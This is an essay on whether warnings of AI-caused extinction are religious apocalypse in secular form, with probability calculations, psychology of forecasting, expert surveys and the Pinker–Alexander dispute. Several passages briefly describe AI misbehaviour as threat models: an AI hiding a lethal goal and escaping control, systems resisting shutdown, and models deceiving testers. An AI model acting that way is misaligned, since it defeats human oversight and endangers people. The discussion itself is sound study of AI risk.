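The dates in these predictions were often wrong, and usually too early. Goodman and Krymm expected the nuclear industry to build far more in 25 years than it has built in 50, and the children in Strauss's audience still had electricity meters in their homes when they were old. But Wells set his atomic war eleven years after the real bombs fell, and admitted in his preface to being "rather a slow prophet". The aeroplane had already arrived about twenty years earlier than he had forecast. It is therefore reasonable to doubt a predicted date for a transformative technology, but not to assume that the technology will arrive later.

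The predictions were also too absolute. Soddy and Wells expected atomic energy to end the struggle for existence, but it became one of several ways to generate electricity. *One World or None* left out a third possibility, in which rival states kept their bombs for eighty years without using them in war. Strauss came closer on matters that had little to do with atomic energy. Flying has become fast and very safe, famines are much rarer, though they have not ended, and life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 50 years to over 73. Vaccines, fertilisers and better crops brought about much of this improvement, with no single turning point.

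The danger of nuclear war was real despite these mistakes. In 1909 Soddy was mixing physics with alchemy and the Garden of Eden, and his lost race never existed, but he was right about atomic energy. Wells's fictional professor, borrowing from Soddy, told his audience that a pint bottle of uranium oxide held at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting all the uranium in that bottle would release several times more.

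The nuclear scientists did better at describing what a bomb could do than at predicting how governments would respond to it. Einstein thought that great powers with full sovereignty would inevitably go to war, and Wells thought that only a catastrophe could unite them. The claims that other nations could build the bomb and that no defence would stop every missile did not depend on such political predictions. Technical predictions also call for caution, however, because a technology such as Drexler's nanotechnology assemblers may be possible but still a very long way off.

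## Does resemblance to religion count against the claims?

Soddy's religious imagery did not make him wrong about atomic energy, but critics of AI predictions often treat religious origins as a reason to doubt them. These critics need to show that the predictions came from religion and that beliefs with religious origins deserve less trust.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

In 1949, the German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case that modern ideas of progress descend from religion. He argued that Jews and Christians had taught Europeans to see history as a line running towards a fulfilment, whereas the ancient Greeks had mostly seen it as a cycle. Modern thinkers, in his view, kept the line but replaced the fulfilment God had promised with progress. Löwith read Karl Marx this way, with the workers as the chosen people and the final crisis of capitalism as the last judgement.

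Löwith meant this as an attack. Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* why it would be serious. Modern people claim to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on reason alone, but that claim is false if their central idea is a religious one they adopted without admitting it.

Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in 1964 that progress was not eschatology in disguise. Christians expected God to end history from outside, while progress comes from people inside history who build on earlier discoveries. He thought people could believe in progress only after the apocalypse had failed to arrive. As the centuries passed without it, they began to think of history as something they made themselves.

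Blumenberg conceded that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask where history as a whole was going and to expect an answer. When the Christian answer lost its authority, modern thinkers used the idea of progress to answer the same question, and expanded a modest idea into grand theories of history's final goal. He called this "reoccupation", because a new idea moves into the position that an old one has left empty.

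On Löwith's view, Kurzweil's singularity is the Kingdom of God under another name, and readers who reject one should reject the other. Blumenberg's view lets readers judge Kurzweil's claims separately. They can check whether computers are improving quickly, while his claim that this improvement will wake up the universe and give it a purpose answers a question people learned to ask from religion.

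### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan sides with Blumenberg. In a 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, he distinguished sharply between extinction and apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because God delivers final justice and history turns out to have had a meaning. In an extinction, the only creatures who care about right and wrong disappear, and the physical universe continues without them. Moynihan calls this "the ending of sense". He considers extinction a modern idea because it requires a universe with no inherent tendency to bring about what humans value.

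Yudkowsky and Soares predict an event that leaves nobody to reward or punish. The ancient texts have no real equivalent, so by this distinction the prediction is not a retelling of Revelation.

In his 2024 essay on AI, Moynihan still thinks extinction is a new idea, but he now believes people often use it to meet old religious needs. He suspects he did so himself at the end of his book. He finds traces of Christianity on both sides of the AI debate.

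The accelerationists, on one side, want AI to advance without restraint, some of them even if it leaves humanity behind. Moynihan compares them to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral rules. A more recent forerunner is the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that technology was building a planetary mind and that its completion would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

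Moynihan compares people who worry about AI safety to late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who asked what an all-powerful God could do if nothing limited him. These theologians distinguished God's "absolute" power, everything he could possibly do, from his "ordered" power, what he does while keeping to his own laws. Moynihan sees a similar distinction between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one. He also thinks some safety advocates hope an aligned AI will answer every question and bring history to a perfect close, much as Christians hoped for the millennium.

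The comparison with Ockham is clever, but it is weak evidence of descent from theology. Anyone who thinks carefully about an agent with unlimited power will probably separate what it could do from what it will do, whether or not they have read any theology. A record of who read whom would be better evidence, and the hopeful account has a partial one. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the 1959 English edition of Teilhard's main book.

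The fear of machines has at least one source in biology rather than religion. In his 1951 warning about machines, Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by Samuel Butler. The people of Erewhon have destroyed their machines because a professor convinced them that the machines were evolving and would overtake their makers. Butler developed the idea after reading Charles Darwin.

### Is it only a Western story?

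If the story comes from Christianity, people from other religious backgrounds should tell it less often. Geraci's comparison with Japan tests this. He found that American and European enthusiasts hoped to leave their bodies behind, while Japanese roboticists put much more effort into humanoid robots that could live among people. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit objects as well as living things. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, a Buddhist, argued that robots could have the buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. People with these beliefs have less reason to see escape from the body as salvation.

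Geraci later did fieldwork among scientists and engineers in southern India. Hindu images and rituals were still part of life in leading laboratories there, but transhumanist ideas were also spreading. This may be because the ideas appeal to people everywhere, or because Indian engineers had read Kurzweil. Japan, India and the United States have shared books, films and conferences for decades, so they are not three independent cases.

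Japan and India also have apocalyptic traditions of their own. Many medieval Japanese Buddhists believed the final age of decline in the Buddha's teaching had begun in 1052. Hindus traditionally expect a saviour named Kalki to end the present dark age, although the cycle of ages then starts again. Expecting powerful AI soon does not seem to require a Christian upbringing. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

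Geraci's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement* also offers an explanation that would apply to everyone. People pay more attention to bad things than to good ones, so a group that believes in a cosmic struggle will easily conclude that evil is winning. Their alarm fades with time, leaving room for hope. If this is right, similar stories could arise in many places without anyone passing them on. The comparisons therefore support a Christian influence on the dream of leaving the body, but they explain the fear of extinction much less well.

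Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at Britain's Open University, thinks Geraci mistakes a Western story for a universal one. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he objects to the word "our" in Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns". Geraci describes the purified body of the future without mentioning race, although every human body has skin and the people who imagine this future are mostly white, male and Western.

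Ali also complains that Geraci leaves out the role of Islam as the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whose prophecies influenced later ideas of progress, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus shared some of Joachim's expectations and hoped to free Jerusalem. (Geraci's later book does connect medieval apocalyptic thinking with Europe's encounters with Muslims.)

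White writers have long produced alarmed books about the decline of the West when other peoples challenged its power. Ali suggests that talk of existential risk from AI belongs with these books, as a strategy for keeping white dominance, though "possibly one that is merely rhetorical". The history shows that apocalyptic stories have served political ends. But to show that warnings about AI serve this particular end, Ali would need evidence about what the people who give them want or achieve, and he relies mainly on historical parallels and on who belongs to the community.

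### The debunking argument

Even a complete family tree would leave open whether AI is dangerous. Thelot makes the move from ancestry to credibility more openly than most critics. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Warnings about AI have the same structure as earlier prophecies of the end.
2. The earlier prophecies expressed people's anxieties, and the end did not come.
3. Warnings about AI are therefore probably expressions of anxiety too, and policymakers need not worry much about them.

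For the first step, Thelot fits the AI story to a template with six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. The superintelligence corresponds to the Antichrist because it deceives people by pretending to be good. The story fits the template partly because it combines different people's views. The corrupt present and the utopia come mostly from people who long to leave their bodies, and the threat to survival comes from people who fear extinction, so few individuals believe all six stages. For the second step, Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world.

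The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because of their experiments.

People who warn about AI have given reasons too. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) rests its warning of human extinction on premises about the abilities and goals of machines, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's book does. Each premise is open to challenge, but none mentions God or the meaning of history, so refuting the argument requires showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

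The origin of a belief matters when people have to take it on trust. Most people cannot judge a technical argument about AI themselves, so they have to consider how reliable its supporters are. Probability theory shows how much a resemblance to prophecy should change anyone's mind.

### How much evidence is in the form?

Suppose that 10% of warnings of total catastrophe are true. Suppose also that the apocalyptic form, with its turning point, total change, nearness and all-or-nothing outcome, appears in 95% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones. These numbers are only for illustration. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 are true and 95 of those have the form, while 900 are false and 720 of those have it. The chance that a warning with the form is true is therefore

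95 / (95 + 720) ≈ 11.7%

The apocalyptic form has raised the estimate only slightly, because a true warning of total catastrophe can hardly avoid that form. Someone who correctly predicted that an asteroid would destroy all life next year would have to describe a near, sudden and total event.

Critics may think that the form is more common in false warnings. The table shows what would follow, again starting from 10%.

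| True warnings with the form | False warnings with the form | Chance that a warning with the form is true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 9% | 99% | 1.0% |

The form would have to be eleven times as common in false warnings as in true ones to lower the estimate from 10% to 1%. That is hard to believe of features such as total change. It is more plausible for features that a true warning doesn't need, such as a promise that those who accept the message will be saved, so a critic who wanted to use the resemblance as evidence would do better to look for those.

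The record of past warnings can matter much more than their form, because it affects the starting estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials, gives 1/(*n* + 2). After 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, that is about 0.5%. If 95% of true warnings and 80% of false ones have the form, as before, the estimate rises only to about 0.6%.

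Thelot's list is therefore a better argument than the six-stage template. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, though, because nobody would be left to compile it, an effect called the anthropic shadow. A critic who groups AI warnings with failed prophecies because they share a form has also already used that form to lower the starting probability, and using it to lower the estimate again would count the same evidence twice.

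### Would people believe it anyway?

A stronger version of the debunking argument concerns why people believe the warnings. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees will be right on some days, but nobody can learn anything about the weather from it. Similarly, if people in a Christian culture would expect machines to bring the end of the world whether or not the danger was real, their expectation is no evidence of danger. In the calculation above, the two percentages would be equal, so the 10% would not change.

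This argument makes it unreasonable to treat the number of believers as evidence, but it does not make the belief false. Other people can still examine the believers' arguments without trusting anyone. The argument also applies to disbelief. Löwith's original target was faith in progress, so someone who dismissed the warnings because things have always got better would also be relying on a belief that people would hold whether or not it was true.

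Whether the believers are insensitive to evidence is a factual question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge that the companies spread fear for profit. The early warnings are weaker evidence against the religious explanation, because people who inherited their fear would also have had it before there was much AI to observe.

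Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, is a better counterexample. He used to think that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he said in 2023 that recent language models had changed his mind. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as later putting the danger to humanity's existence above 50%. His views did respond to evidence, but that evidence was about how capable the machines were becoming, which is only half of what the warnings claim. It is less clear how evidence about people's ability to control the machines has affected anyone's estimate.

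### Which past predictions should count?

The figure of 0.5% came from comparing AI with predictions of the end of the world. Statisticians call the group of cases used for such a comparison a reference class, and the choice of class is often disputable. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs both to the group of older smokers, whose risk of heart disease is high, and to the group of marathon runners, whose risk is low.

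AI warnings belong to several groups with very different records:

- Predictions of the end of the world have all failed so far.
- Warnings by scientists about technologies in their own field have a mixed record, with the nuclear physicists right about the bomb and wrong about politics.
- Predictions about AI were for decades much too hopeful. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported widespread disappointment among AI researchers, and Japan's expensive Fifth Generation computer project ended quietly in 1992. More recently, many forecasters have expected too little.
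- Encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, such as humans and other large animals, have often gone badly for the less capable.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) tends to treat technological scares as one broad class, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It also accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately from the trend.

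People who defend the warnings reply that the prophets on Thelot's list failed for reasons that do not apply to AI. Most of those prophets interpreted scripture, and their failures are weak evidence about a different method. The defenders are right that a past failure is relevant only if its cause is still present. This rules out comparisons with calculations from the Book of Daniel, but not with every failed prediction. The Year 2000 problem was also a real technical fault, and some people exaggerated its consequences and stockpiled food. Someone who argues from a fault in today's AI to the death of everyone could be exaggerating in the same way.

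Accurate predictions can distinguish a warning from failed prophecies, as they have in climate science. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate projections made since 1970 with the warming that followed, and found that ten had matched it closely. Researchers who warn about AI can also point to predictions that have come true, such as that models would deceive their testers, but nobody has yet assembled a comparable set of predictions.

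Anyone who cannot choose a single class can combine several. Giving equal weight to a class in which 0.5% of warnings are true and another in which 20% are true produces a figure of about 10%, the starting point of the first calculation. A person who gave nine-tenths of the weight to the first class, which is mostly failed prophecies, would start from about 2.5%. Much of the disagreement about whether resemblance to religion counts against the claims is about those weights.

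### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether fears of extinction were reasonable. Pinker wrote *Enlightenment Now*, a well-known defence of progress, and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander had grown tired of Pinker's social media posts, and on 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" and wrote that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. In October, Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker replied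 at much greater length in November.

Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) points out that both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. Their main disagreement is about what intelligence is.

Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just short of the human level. He notes that models that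 translate well also tend to write sonnets and forecast politics well, and that psychologists have found a similar general factor in rats and primates.

Alexander has the stronger case on whether machines will keep improving. In 2022 he argued, against Pinker, that larger models would overcome the simple failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. Later models did the sum easily, and Alexander reports that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, and it matches Amodei's about the slow pace of biology. We also can't infer from a machine's general intelligence whether it would want to harm anyone.

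Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) lists six steps that would be needed for this to happen: someone builds a superhuman AI that can invent an extraordinary weapon, the AI acquires the goal of killing everyone, it hides this goal and escapes control, it obtains the physical means, it overcomes all resistance, and it carries out the plan in an unpredictable world. For the whole chain to have a 30% chance, each step would need to be about 82% likely, since 0.82^6 ≈ 0.30. If each step were 50% likely, the total would be under 2%.

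The multiplication is correct, but each probability has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A machine that could invent such a weapon would probably also be good at hiding its plans and obtaining materials, so the later figures might well be high. The list also leaves out some routes to extinction, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which people die as a side effect. If there were three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Pinker's calculation is therefore a good objection to a single detailed story but a weaker one to the general claim.

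The quarrel also concerns the people involved. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes an earlier statement in which Pinker criticised the AI-risk community for chaining one dubious assumption to another. He also mentioned that its membership overlaps with the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and mocked the hope of filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. Alexander accused Pinker of making or promoting claims that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker denied that such remarks were his main contribution.

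| Argument | Who makes it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of abilities, limited by experiment | Pinker | AI |
| Models keep improving, with no known ceiling below the human level | Alexander | AI |
| Extinction requires six unlikely steps | Pinker | AI |
| Believers pile one dubious assumption on another | Pinker | The believers, until he names the assumptions |
| Believers also hope to fill the galaxy with uploaded minds | Pinker | The believers |
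| Pinker has repeatedly underestimated AI | Alexander | Pinker's reliability as a forecaster |
| Pinker's writing is dishonourable | Alexander | Pinker |

Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments have to decide whose forecasts to trust, so it is fair to consider Pinker's run of wrong predictions about AI. The believers' sex, private lives and hopes for the galaxy are much less relevant, since none of them has any known connection with bad forecasting. Pinker was wrong about how fast the models would improve, but Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on what the machines would do with their abilities, and neither man has a checkable record on that question.

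## How does the form affect estimates of risk?

A warning that resembles an old prophecy can still be true, but its form may affect how likely people think it is. James Hughes (2008) tries to describe the resulting errors in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hughes is a sociologist and a transhumanist, so he shares many of the hopes he examines.

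Hughes starts with three Christian views of what people must do before the perfected world arrives. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until Christ returns, and think nobody can change the date or the outcome. Amillennialists believe the promised kingdom has already begun, through the Church. Post-millennialists believe people must first build a righteous society, and some of them campaigned against slavery and alcohol for that reason. He finds secular versions of all three among Marxists. Some waited for capitalism to collapse by its own laws, some thought Stalin's Soviet Union was already a paradise, and Leninists thought a revolutionary party had to lead the workers there.

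Premillennialists tend towards fatalism. Movements that depend on one leader or group, which Hughes calls messianic, make the opposite mistake and exaggerate what a few people can do. He also lists excessive optimism and excessive pessimism as biases, and gives cases where each of the four attitudes would be reasonable.

| Bias | Typical error | When the attitude is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Underestimating danger | The end of the Cold War, 1989–1991 |
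| Apocalyptic pessimism | Overestimating danger | The Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Fatalism | Assuming that nothing people do will matter | A burst of radiation from colliding stars |
| Messianism | Assuming that one person, group or project must save everyone | The careers of a few people, such as Gandhi |

Hughes wants to keep the energy that such beliefs give people, since fear of the Year 2000 problem helped get the repairs done. He proposes a "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people who notice one of the four attitudes in themselves check whether they have ignored other explanations. He also recommends asking what laws and public pressure could change, because all four attitudes lead people to neglect politics. Kurzweil does badly by this standard, since he argues that progress has continued unhindered through wars and depressions, while Yudkowsky and Soares do better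 because they want a treaty.

Some evidence supports the link between fatalism and passivity. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study in which people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. But Hughes doesn't measure how large any of the biases are, so a forecaster can't tell from his advice how far to move an estimate.

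### Detailed stories

Psychologists have measured how detail affects estimates of probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

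The combination cannot be more likely than one of its parts, because relations are suspended in every future where both things happen. For any events *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*B*)

Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. On average, they gave such a flood a 2.2% chance, but gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be given the cause than how likely both are to happen. An invasion would be an excellent reason to break off relations, so people judge a break likely given an invasion, and this raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

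Some psychologists have objected that people in such experiments understand the word "probable" differently from statisticians. That explains some of the errors but probably not all of them. One test avoided the word by asking people which sequence of colours they would bet on when rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those asked, 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without the last green, although the longer sequence can win only if the shorter one does.

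AI researchers may have made the same error about extinction. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to different wordings of the question. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%, although loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause it. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion could double the median, but the second group's mean was also higher, at about 19% compared with 16%.

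Yudkowsky warned against this effect long before he wrote about AI with Soares. In *Burdensome Details*, he imagines a futurist predicting an arms race with China and asks, "Where did that specific detail come from?" *AI 2027* has hundreds of such details. Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that each specific detail is unlikely. Readers may still estimate a higher risk than they would have if given only the conclusion.

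Details are useful for purposes other than estimating risk. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A detailed scenario is also easier to check afterwards, as Lifland and Kokotajlo have done with theirs.

### Stages and routes

A story usually describes one route to its ending, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that this creates a second problem. People who judge by stories rate an outcome that needs several likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

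Suppose a story about AI has five stages, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

A reader who finds every stage convincing could easily think the ending more likely than not. Now suppose instead that there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

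1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

A reader who dismisses each route as unlikely could easily estimate the total risk at close to 10%. The two dangers are almost equally large, but the one told as a story looks larger than it is, and the one presented as a list looks smaller.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages seems to be the obvious correction, and Pinker used it against Alexander. Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages is usually stronger than people thought, so Silver should have given the later stages higher odds.

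People also hesitate to say that anything is 98% likely. If they give each stage no more than 80% or 90%, their overall estimate depends heavily on how many stages they choose.

| Number of stages | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the question of whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six stages. He gave the stages probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later he had raised the total to more than 10%. If he had given every stage 90%, the total would have been 53%, so modest disagreements about each stage can produce a very large disagreement about the result.

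The method also gives a low figure for the opposite conclusion. Someone could list five things that must go right for humanity to survive superintelligence and give each an 80% chance, which would put survival at 33% and disaster at 67%. A forecaster who works through both lists will probably get two answers that don't add up to 100%, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much the choice of stages affects the result.

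### Two endings

*AI 2027* ends in either extinction or a settled solar system, with nothing in between. Suppose someone gives disaster a 20% chance, utopia 30% and all other outcomes 50%. If they forgot about the other outcomes but kept the same ratio of disaster to utopia, both estimates would double, to 40% and 60%.

An experiment about cars suggests that people forget possible causes when a diagram leaves them out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a shorter diagram without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief. They should have given "all other problems" about 47% to account for the missing causes, but they gave it 14%.

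Reading a story with two endings differs from filling in a diagram, and readers may remember that other outcomes are possible. If they forget, the effect would inflate their hopes as much as their fears. The effect is strongest for people who take their list of outcomes from the story. A forecaster can reduce it by writing down several middling futures, including slow harms with no single turning point, before estimating any probabilities.

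### Very large stakes

If the whole future is at stake, the size of the probability can seem not to matter. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this with smaller stakes by asking students how much they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20.

| What the students wanted to avoid | Median payment at 1% risk | Median payment at 99% risk |
|---|---|---|
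| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Rottenstreich and Hsee found that probability affected students' judgments about money but made little difference to their judgments about pain. The same was true of a pleasant prospect. Offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, most students chose the money if they were certain to receive the prize, but the kiss if they had only a 1% chance of it. The researchers concluded that people give less weight to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings, as extinction and immortality surely do.

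Hughes thought something similar had affected American public health spending. Twelve years before Covid-19, he argued that apocalyptic fears had helped draw money and attention to bioterrorism, although new infectious diseases such as pandemic flu were both more likely and deadlier.

Probability matters just as much to expected value when the stakes are high. Reducing a risk from 10% to 9% saves ten times as many lives on average as reducing it from 1% to 0.9%, whether a thousand people are in danger or everyone. But large stakes make even a small probability worth acting on. A government could reasonably pay for better monitoring of AI companies whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 10%, because monitoring is cheap. It would need a much better estimate before banning a technology that could also save lives. Writers who rely on astronomical stakes, as Bostrom did in his waste calculation,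 have little reason to refine the probability, since almost any figure above zero leads them to the same conclusion.

### What experts estimate

A person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). The figure became popular because it is short, but it combines the questions of when powerful AI will arrive, whether people will be able to control it, and how bad a failure would be.

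The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues separated the outcomes better by asking respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run results of AI that can do every task better than humans, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". About 15% of the researchers contacted responded, 2,778 in all. The median respondent gave 5% to the extremely bad category, which included human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Good results seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of them gave at least 5% to the extremely bad category. Of those who thought bad results more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to the extremely good one.

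Most researchers thus spread their estimates widely and did not choose between two endings. The scale may have encouraged this, because people who see five boxes tend to put something in each. A question with only "extinction" and "no extinction" might well have produced higher figures for extinction.

Careful people can also reach very different estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in AI gave 3%. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed their minds. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and specialists had given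 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But neither group was clearly more accurate across all the short-term questions, so the results did not settle whose estimate of extinction to trust.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two broad views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such arguments. This could mean that the arguments are convincing, or that worried people are more likely to look for them.

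More recent work has tested forecasts of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasters overestimated that year's progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted faster progress on the benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with progress over a longer period, 18 months, and reports that most people underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

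Modestly discounting the company leaders' forecasts would therefore have made them more accurate. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to expect what they predicted within six months to take six to 18 months. Dismissing the forecasts altogether because they sounded like prophecy would have been a mistake. However, these results concern the machines' abilities, and a forecaster who was right about those could still be wrong about whether the machines will be dangerous.

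### Dates that move

A prophet who names a near date must soon explain why nothing has happened. William Miller, an American farmer and lay preacher, expected Christ to return by 1844. After the prediction failed, some of his followers went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The political scientist Michael Barkun told PBS that many apocalyptic beliefs involve a sequence of events, so believers can still expect the later ones when an early one fails to occur. He noticed that texts about the year 2000 increasingly contained predictions for a decade or two afterwards.

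The technology writer Kevin Kelly has suggested that people predict the singularity within their own expected lifetimes because they hope to see it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 predictions about AI in 2012 and did not find it. However, over a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after the person made them, which is soon enough to interest people but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong soon.

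Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and have published an unusually full record of how their forecasts have changed. The table gives the date by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

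| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the change when forecasters moved their dates later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts a new date in the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously with the original 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared two different things. In April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year, but the median was later. For example, if AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next few years,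 2027 would be the most likely year but the median would fall in 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved by about three years. But the original forecast had 2027 in its title, so the project should have expected people to remember that year.

A forecaster can revise often and still reason well. One who can predict that next year's estimate will be later should move the current estimate later now, so a well-reasoned series of estimates should move in both directions. Kokotajlo's estimate moved much closer between 2018 and 2022, further away in 2025 and closer again in 2026. He based these changes mostly on measurements, such as how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was doubling. Failed religious prophecies, by contrast, usually move later because the predicted date has passed.

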